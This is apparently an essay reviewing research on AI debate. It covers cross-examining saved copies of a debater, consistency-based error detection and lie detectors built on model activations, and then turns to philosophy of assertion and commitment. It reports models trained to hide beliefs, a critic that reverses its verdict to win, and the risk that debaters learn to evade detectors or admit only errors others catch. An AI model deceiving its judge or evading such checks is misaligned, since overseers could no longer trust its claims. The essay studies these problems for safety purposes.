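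These results support the idea behind cross-examination, since false claims failed far more often than true ones. But if one apparent lie decides the debate, wrongly rejected claims are a serious problem, because an honest debater makes many claims and its opponent can question any of them. If each true claim has a 4% chance of rejection and the rejections are independent, a debater with twenty true claims has a 56% chance of losing at least one. If the chance of rejection is 15% per claim, that rises to 96%.

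Some rejections had little to do with contradictions. The examiner gave no clear verdict in 9% to 15% of examinations, depending on the models, and the team counted all of these as rejections.

Other errors came from loose wording. The examinee correctly claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", then listed two co-writers under questioning. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of three writers. Yet it accepted the claim that Lee Daniels was "the producer of *Precious*", even though the examinee had listed six producers. An honest debater who simplifies to save space could also have a true claim rejected.

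When the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had usually supported it with more errors. In one case the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six, and repeated the number when questioned. It also said, correctly, that an octahedron has eight faces and twelve edges. In a solid of this kind there are always two more corners and faces combined than edges, so these numbers can't all be right, but the examiner missed the contradiction.

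### How this differs from questioning a saved copy

Cohen and colleagues gave both models the outputs of earlier rounds, so the examinee could see its claim and its previous answers. This makes no difference at the first question, because a copy saved straight after the claim would have the same context. Later questions resemble follow-ups to a copy that has already answered, and none went to a fresh copy. A model trying to keep its answers consistent would therefore have had an easier time than under the 2019 rules.

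The examinee had no reward for defending its claim, however, and could abandon it at the first question, as it did with Hera. The team also tested claims that the models had made up when told to answer a question wrongly. ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its own invented claims, but it hadn't been told to defend them. A dishonest debater gains by defending a false claim, so it should be harder to catch than the models in these tests.

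### Mistakes that every copy repeats

Other researchers ask a model the same question several times in separate conversations and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that it is making something up. This is close to asking a saved copy of a debater the same question ten times, except that the model has no argument in its context.

*The Detectability Gap* (2026) distinguishes "flickering" errors, where the model gives a different wrong answer each time, from "ghost" errors, where it repeats the same one. Comparing copies of the model can expose only flickering errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked the small model Llama-3-8B each question ten times. For about 12% of its invented answers, all ten responses were identical.

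Stronger models are more likely to give the same answer when asked a question again. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 92% to 97% of the questions in an official law school admission test. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, they did so on 89% to 95%, compared with 35% to 45% for small models. Majority voting corrected two of Claude Opus 4's first answers on the official test, so the paper's conclusion that the leading models reproduced their few errors identically is slightly too strong. But on the larger set, voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's first answers.

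The largest of these studies, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), shows that a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers per question. On about three quarters of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent but slightly more accurate.

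GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it answered these questions without reasoning first. A few of the questions also seem to have wrong or ambiguous official answers. Ding ran a smaller check on newer models. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Agreement was therefore better evidence of a correct answer for Sonnet, even though Opus agreed with itself more often.

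*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern with contracts. Four systems made 93 judgements about them, each under 12 conditions. One system, Jev, gave the same answer every time in 84 cases, but 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet did so in 76 cases and was wrong in six of them. A judge who scored the systems by consistency alone would prefer Jev to Claude Sonnet.

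The form of the question also matters. On GPQA, the model picks one of four options, so it can easily repeat a wrong answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, agreement among a model's answers was a better guide to correctness for every model and prompt that Ding tested. This suggests that a questioner should ask for a number or a description where possible, rather than a yes or no. The iceberg question, whether "displacement" includes the air, has only two possible answers, so repeating it would reveal little on its own.

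Changing how a question is presented can also reveal inconsistencies that repeating it unchanged would miss. Ding put the four answer options for 48 questions in two new orders. GPT-4.1's most frequent answer stayed the same in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%. Part of the earlier agreement therefore came from the models preferring or avoiding certain positions in the list.

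Asking a different model is only a partial solution, because models from different companies make some of the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 GPQA questions they both failed, where about five matches would be expected by chance.

These findings raise a concern about penalising contradictions in training. The diversity method trained models to vary their answers when unsure, so that errors would show up. A penalty for contradictions discourages this variation and could turn flickering errors into ghost errors, leaving a debater just as wrong but harder to catch.

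### True claims that don't survive questioning

An honest debater needs to know how often a model contradicts itself about things it gets right. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) estimated this for 16 older, mostly small models by varying the prompts without changing what the questions asked, for example by reordering the options. On two sets of questions, one about common misconceptions and one about medicine, the models typically answered 25% to 30% correctly but were consistently correct on only 15% to 20%. So roughly a third or more of their right answers were unstable.

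One model changed its answer to about 60% of the medical questions depending on the order, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy stays the same when a model gains as many right answers as it loses, so a debater with a high score can still contradict itself on a particular claim.

Ganesh and colleagues tested four common methods for spotting invented answers. On questions about misconceptions, all four separated stable answers from unstable ones, but none reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. On each of the other two main datasets, three of the four did distinguish right from wrong. The results therefore only partly support their conclusion that such methods detect consistency and not correctness.

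More recent models still have trouble with facts they seem to have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its attempts.

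Two of the four questions reversed the fact being tested. For example, a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig may be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed at least one of the four questions on 26% to 34% of all facts. With reasoning, they failed at least one on 11% or 12%.

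This is probably the closest available measure of an honest debater's risk, but it doesn't directly give the rate of false alarms. A debater would presumably claim only facts it could recall at least once without help, which should lower the risk. But a fact failed the test only if the model usually answered one of the questions wrongly, while a hostile questioner needs just one wrong answer, which raises the risk.

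The results suggest ways to protect honest debaters. Saved copies should be allowed to reason before answering and to choose between suggested answers, because the models recognised the right answer to a reversed question about as easily as to a direct one, even when they couldn't produce it. Giving them a choice conflicts with the advice to ask open questions, which expose errors better. It also matters who writes the questions, since a dishonest debater would choose the form most likely to make its opponent answer wrongly.

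Obscure facts pose the greatest risk. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of the facts it had stored from the most-visited Wikipedia pages but only 63% of those from the least-visited ones. An expert debater arguing about an unfamiliar subject will often depend on obscure facts. Rewording alone made no significant difference in these tests, so a questioner who only rewords a question would do less harm than one who reverses it.

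### Errors, indecision and lies

A debater may contradict itself without lying. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example, chosen for its unusually high variation. When researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every sample. It may have had no settled answer to conceal. A judge who saw two contradictory samples would be wrong to infer that either answer was deliberately deceptive.

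Whether a debater was lying or mistaken may not matter much for training, because debate is supposed to reward correct answers. It matters more if one proven lie decides the debate, since a judge might mistake a confused answer for a lie.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that tested whether tools can detect when a model is lying. Irving was also the lead author of the original proposal for AI debate. The study defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a model that repeats a false claim it believes isn't lying.

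In one of its methods, the researchers follow the model's statement with the question "Did you lie in the last message?" and require a yes or no. They then run a small classifier on the model's activations as it answers, and disregard the answer itself. They trained the classifier on examples in which the model was honest, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it.

The question comes right after the statement, so the model is in the same position as a saved copy of a debater. But the method relies on the model's internal activity rather than a comparison of its answers, so an opponent couldn't use it just by quoting a transcript.

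The researchers compared their method with an earlier classifier that reads a model's activations while it makes the statement, and with a method that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for shifts in the probabilities of the answers. They first told models to lie about quiz questions that the models could answer correctly. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption that every user is female, and checked that the models' private reasoning mentioned what they were hiding.

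The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the statement | 85% | 52% |
| "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Part of the fall came from the cut-off, the score above which a method classes a statement as a lie. Another measure, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. On the trained models, that chance was 75% for both the follow-up question and the method that reads the statement.

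A separate model that read the trained models' private reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as being 95% sure that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They think the detectors may still help as part of a wider audit. They also note that testing any lie detector is difficult, because to show that it missed a lie, researchers must first prove that the model believed something else, which itself requires a way to detect the lie.

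None of these models had trained against the detectors. If a detector's score affected a debater's reward, training could teach the debater to evade the detector. The study doesn't measure how well the detectors would work after such training.

The trained models also show why indirect questions can work better than accusations. The model with the hidden assumption said it had no information when a user asked whether it thought they were male or female. But when asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine verb form "allée". Separate copies given these two requests would contradict each other, though a judge would have to understand French grammar to notice.

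### Suspects interviewed apart

Police usually question suspects separately, much as a judge questions provers who can't communicate with each other. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* (Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla, 2016) reviews 20 studies of people lying together, most of them in pairs. Thirteen used separate interviews.

Liars in these studies tended to prepare a joint story and keep it simple and vague to avoid contradicting each other. Truthful people relied on their memories and seldom prepared. As a result, the liars' accounts were often as consistent as the truthful ones, so comparing rehearsed stories reveals little.

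Interviewers can try to get around a liar's preparation by asking unexpected questions. As *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains, a truthful person can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent something on the spot. In an experiment by Aldert Vrij and colleagues, some pairs had eaten together in a restaurant and others only pretended that they had. Interviewers asked each person the usual questions, then unexpected ones about details such as the layout of the room. The lying pairs' answers agreed less than the truthful pairs' answers, but only on the unexpected questions. Comparing each pair's answers to those questions correctly classified up to 80% of the liars and truth-tellers.

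Other studies have found related effects in people interviewed alone. In one about travel plans, liars and truth-tellers gave similar answers to expected questions, but the liars gave fewer details when answering unexpected ones.

The technique does not always help the interviewer. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, asked people unexpected questions about how they had planned a task and where and when they had carried it out. Interviewers still did no better than chance at telling who was lying. This is consistent with the restaurant result, which came from systematically comparing two people's answers and not from an interviewer's impression. The difference suggests that a debate judge needs to see the answers side by side.

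*Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* tested a version of this with one suspect questioned twice. People who read transcripts of both interviews without special instructions judged about 75% of the cases correctly. The researchers recommend asking only about details that nearly every real witness would remember, because "I don't know" doesn't indicate lying if honest people don't know either. They also warn that truthful suspects with poor memories may give evasive or inconsistent answers. Honest debaters may do the same when asked about obscure facts.

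Two suspects who tell the truth about eating at the restaurant agree because they both saw it, while two who lie have to invent the room separately. Copies of one model, however, may well invent the same detail. An unexpected question exposes the copies only if chance leads them to different answers or if the answer conflicts with something else they have said.

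## Whether a debater held in this way is committed to what it says

Police can hold a suspect to a story because a person told it. When a language model makes a claim in a debate, it is less clear that anyone has taken on an obligation. Several theories in the philosophy of language bear on this question because they explain assertion, the act of presenting something as true, by what it commits the speaker to.

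### Keeping a record of claims

Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, described dialogue as a game in which each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of what that speaker has stated or accepted. Each move can add statements to the list or remove them. The speaker need not believe the statements on the list. The list can contain contradictions, and it need not include everything that follows from the statements on it. A speaker can remove a statement *S* with the move "No commitment *S*". If a speaker's list contains both *S* and its opposite, the other speaker can demand "Resolve *S*", and the first speaker must then withdraw one of the two.

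Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) combines Hamblin's permissive kind of dialogue with a stricter kind in which speakers can retract almost nothing. Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) distinguishes assertions from concessions. A speaker has to defend an assertion if asked, whereas a concession only lets the other side use the statement in its own argument. If Peter is arguing that the fine skating weather will last, and Olga concedes that the almanac is right, he can use that in his argument but can't demand that she prove the almanac right.

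The duty to defend is central to Robert Brandom's work. In his 1983 essay *Asserting*, a speaker who asserts something must justify it if challenged, and licenses others to repeat it and reason from it. A speaker who can't justify the claim loses the right to rely on it.

John MacFarlane adds a rule that speakers must retract an earlier assertion if it is not true as judged from their present situation, according to the summary in *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026).

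Most of this has a counterpart in AI debate.

| AI debate | Philosophical accounts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Commitment store | The transcript still shows claims that a debater has withdrawn |
| Objection | Challenge | An objection makes a claim of its own, while a challenge can be a bare "Why?" |
| Recursion | Justification | Only one disputed point goes forward to the next round |
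| Ceding an objection | Concession | The ceded point becomes part of the debater's own argument |
| Losing | Sanction | The debater loses the whole debate, not just the use of one claim |

The match is weakest when a debater cedes an objection. If an honest debater cedes one that it still thinks is probably false, Krabbe would call that a mere concession, but the 2019 rules treat the objection as if the debater had asserted it. This rarely matters in practice, since the opponent who raised the objection has no reason to ask the debater to defend it.

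Hamblin's list contains only what a speaker has said or accepted. Cross-examination goes further, because an opponent with a saved copy of the debater can also find out what it would have said if asked. Walton and Krabbe allow for something similar when they distinguish "light-side" commitments, which a speaker has openly made, from "dark-side" commitments, which others can only infer from the speaker's background and behaviour. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter reminds Olga that she has always trusted the almanac completely, and she admits it. Krabbe suggests that a speaker who has admitted such a commitment should not be able to withdraw it for the rest of the dialogue.

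A copy's answer about what "displacement" meant could work in the same way, and the opponent has better evidence than Peter, who has to argue from Olga's past. But Olga presumably trusted the almanac before Peter brought it up, whereas a debater may not have settled on a meaning until its copy answers. In that case, the question partly creates the commitment it seems to uncover.

### Corrections and broken commitments

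People often withdraw claims without having done anything wrong. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* even treats speakers' ability to take back an assertion as a sign that it committed them to something. Krabbe points out that a discussion that starts from a disagreement can succeed only if someone gives up either the claim or the doubt about it. Someone who never retracts, even when faced with good arguments, would hardly count as reasonable.

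Retractions can also wreck an argument. In another of Krabbe's examples, one speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy. When the other concludes that they must therefore accept the man's statement, the first replies that perhaps he isn't really trustworthy.

A saved copy of a debater can't learn from the rest of the debate, so its answer may differ from the live debater's because the live debater has corrected itself or because it has broken a commitment. For questions about meaning, the rules can usually distinguish the two, because learning more can change what a speaker thinks is true but not what it meant earlier. Suppose a copy in the iceberg debate says that "displacement" meant the ice alone. If the live debater accepts this and admits that its argument was wrong, it has changed only its view of the argument. If it insists that it meant the ice and the air all along, the copy's answer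 contradicts it. A debater that had confused the two meanings could admit that too, and its copies' inconsistent answers would support the admission.

Questions about facts are harder. Icard and colleagues give the example of a legal assistant who relies on an outdated rule, tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, and later learns that it is 15. In their formal model, the honesty of a statement depends on what the speaker believed when making it, so learning the correct deadline doesn't turn the mistake into a lie. But if the assistant were a language model, a copy saved before the correction would still answer "30 days", while the current version would answer "15 days". An opponent who showed a judge both answers could make an honest correction look dishonest.

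The debater may have learned something in between. Apart from its own further reasoning, a debater learns only from the transcript during a debate, and mostly from its opponent. The message that gives the debater a reason to change its mind also shows it which change would help it win. Adding that message to the copy's context and asking again wouldn't show whether the debater changed its answer honestly, because honest and dishonest debaters might both change their answers.

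Whether the change helps or hurts the debater's case is better evidence. A debater that makes a correction that hurts its case is probably sincere, although it might give up a minor point to seem candid. The back-stabbing critic in the MATS experiment reversed its verdict when this helped it most. Questioning a copy might have exposed some of these reversals. If a copy from just after the first critique had already listed the errors, the critic couldn't have discovered them later. If the copy had reported no errors, that would have proved little, because a critic planning a reversal could have given the same answer.

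Krabbe's rules make motives less important. A speaker can withdraw an assertion without explaining why, but also loses any reasons that supported it or worked together with it. For example, Peter argues that the skating weather will last because John says the almanac predicts it. When Peter gives up on the almanac, he loses John's report as well and has to start again with the weather forecasts. After a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe limited the rule to reasons that depend on one another. If 50 separate studies support a conclusion, withdrawing one does not remove the other 49.

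Under such a rule, a dishonest debater who withdrew the claim about displacement, for whatever reason, would lose its whole argument that the water spills. The rule wouldn't stop back-stabbing, because none of the critic's later objections depended on its earlier approval. The rules could stop back-stabbing by treating the approval as a concession the critic can't take back, or by giving the proposer the last word.

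Withdrawing a claim also requires less of a model than apologising does. The essay *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots' apologies only echo what people say, and that chatbots may not be the kind of agent that can apologise. A withdrawal can still work without regret, as long as the debater stops using the claim.

Icard and colleagues think that honesty requires more than withdrawing a claim under challenge. They distinguish a duty not to state what one doesn't believe, which applies at the moment of speaking, from a persistent duty to retract a statement once one stops believing it. They prove that the first duty never requires anyone to retract an honest mistake. Under the persistent duty, the assistant has to correct the deadline even if the client never asks. Lawyers under the American Bar Association's model rules have a similar duty to correct false statements they made to a court.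 The persistent duty still applies after the appeal period has expired, when a moral theory concerned only with consequences would no longer require a correction.

AI debate gives a debater little reason to admit a mistake its opponent hasn't noticed, because the admission will usually make the debater more likely to lose. Training could therefore teach a model to correct only the errors that others find. A judge who rewarded voluntary corrections would reduce the problem, but might also encourage debaters to plant small errors to correct later.

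### Being held to a claim and undertaking one

None of these rules requires a debater to understand that it has made a commitment. On one view it doesn't need to, because a commitment is something that others can hold a speaker to. Hamblin's list works like this, since it leaves out what speakers privately believe. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, defining "epistemic obligations" as the statements that a speaker can't deny without incoherence. For example, someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. A researcher can test whether a model meets such obligations without first deciding what the model understands.

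Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) asks whether machine-learning systems can commit themselves to a content, and suggests that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on people. Cappelen and Dever expect a more abstract theory to cover machines as well. If they are right, the rules of AI debate could create commitments much as the rules of chess create checkmate. But Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that Cappelen and Dever neither work out such a theory nor show that it would be better than the existing ones.

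In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also regard assertion as a social practice with rules, but conclude that language models can't take part in it. They argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models fine-tuned for correctness may have the descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that nobody can sanction these models.

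According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn place three conditions on being open to sanctions:

- Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

In AI debate, the judge and the opponent keep track of a debater's credibility, and training makes the debater sensitive to the judge's verdicts. It is much less clear that losing is bad for the debater. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it seems wrong to say that pressing the button punishes it. Losing a debate changes a model's weights in a similar way. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss to be bad for it.

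Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much else that is typical of speakers. It can't explain or defend its readings, it can't switch from stating things to asking or joking, and it has nothing like a belief about the temperature. They argue that if it gained these abilities, people would be less sure that it wasn't asserting anything. They think that chatbots, like toddlers, have many of these abilities to some degree, and they call both "proto-asserters". When a toddler who is asked about the day answers "zoo!", it is hard to say whether this is an assertion or only a step towards one.

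Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activation inside two Llama-family models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activations along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false.

A debater that has to explain its terms and defend its claims behaves more like a speaker than a chatbot that nobody questions does. This supports calling it a proto-asserter, but it doesn't answer the objection about sanctions, because recalibration need not be bad for a thermometer, however many abilities the thermometer gains. Models have become far more capable since 2024, but that doesn't settle whether anything matters to them.

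*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, arguing that commitments are not behavioural tendencies and that only a conscious agent can have them. On this view, a model in training doesn't understand the reward as a reason and can't consider whether to accept it. The paper is partly a reply to Gubelmann, who argues that training on human feedback brings language models into some practices with norms. But Gubelmann doesn't fully take the opposite view, and says in a 2024 paper that such models can't perform speech acts "for now".

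*A Categorical Analysis* also concludes that language models can't really lie, only hallucinate. That is hard to reconcile with the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide something, which mentioned it in their private reasoning. Even if these models didn't have beliefs in the full sense, calling their false statements hallucinations ignores the difference between a model that makes a mistake and one that writes one thing in private and another in public.

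*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) bases its argument on Brandom's idea of scorekeeping, in which speakers track one another's commitments and whether each speaker is entitled to them. It argues that people can treat a model's outputs as claims, but that the model doesn't keep score itself, because this requires a practice in which each side assesses the other and holds it accountable. This describes an ordinary chatbot better than a debater, since debaters track each other's claims and challenge the weak ones. A sceptic could reply that the debaters only imitate scorekeeping, but that objection depends on what the models lack internally, as in *A Categorical Analysis*, rather than on the conversation being one-sided.

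A third option is to treat the whole exchange as make-believe, as *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) does with chatbot conversations. AI debate would work just as well on this reading, because a judge can pretend that a debater is committed to a claim and still rule against the debater for contradicting it. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, though there seems to be one.

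Whether a debater is really committed to what it says may not matter for training, since rewards change a model's behaviour whether or not it understands them as reasons. It could matter once nobody is asking follow-up questions. Monti argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots adapt to what users write but don't redirect their own conduct by reflecting on norms. If that is also true of debaters, one that has learned to avoid contradictions because they lose debates may have no reason to avoid them elsewhere. It might still avoid them out of habit, though, and even people who understand their commitments sometimes break them. Whatever their views on consciousness, researchers could test whether a trained debater stays consistent by comparing its answers with and without an opponent.

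### The copy, the model and the developer

If a debate does create commitments, we must be able to say whose they are. The saved copy is a poor candidate because it answers only a question or two and is no longer running when the judge decides the debate. It seems to speak on the debater's behalf, as a child does when sent to buy flour for a parent (an example Williams and Bayne take from Nickel), but it fits neither of the two kinds of proxy that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish. The first kind only passes on someone else's words, while the copy writes its own. The second has to judge what the person it represents would say, and can get this wrong, while the copy doesn't need to guess because it starts from the same weights and context as the debater did.

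It makes more sense to attach commitments to one debater in one debate than to the trained model. The model's weights do last beyond the debate, and training changes them after a loss. But in self-play the same weights argue for both sides, so the model would be committed to both answers whenever the two debaters disagreed. A debater is a role that the model plays, much as a lawyer may argue for a tenant one week and a landlord the next.

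Self-play also makes it harder to meet Butlin and Viebahn's condition that a loss be bad for the speaker. If the two sides' rewards always add up to the same amount, the model playing both gets the same total from every debate, so even if it cared about reward, it would have nothing to lose overall. A separate penalty for contradictions would at least lower that total.

The commitment might instead belong to the developer. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, discusses several philosophers who hold people or companies responsible for what machines say. Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or assertion, and Green and Michel trace a computer's speech acts back to the engineers who designed it. Löhr agrees in some cases. For example, if someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes them an apology.

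Löhr imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. Löhr argues that if it wrongly says the sun is shining, the owner can't reasonably blame Amazon, which neither controlled the statement nor could have predicted it. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people, but here nobody seems to bear them. Löhr prefers to broaden the idea of responsibility so that the chatbot can bear it, rather than conclude that the machine isn't really speaking.

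This argument depends on the assistant learning after the company has sold it. A laboratory that trains debaters controls the learning, so it has less of an excuse. But it can't be asserting everything the debaters claim, because it has them argue for competing answers. It is instead obliged to keep an accurate transcript, run genuine copies and, after training, take responsibility for releasing a model whose statements people will rely on.

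People who later use the trained model take no part in its debates. Löhr argues that a speaker owes the truth to particular listeners, so a debater's commitments, if it has any, are to its opponent and the judge. Suppose a user asks the trained model about melting icebergs and gets an ambiguous answer. The model may have defined "displacement" precisely in hundreds of debates, but the user can't tell from those definitions what the model means this time. To find out, someone would have to save the context of the new conversation and question a copy of the model from that point.
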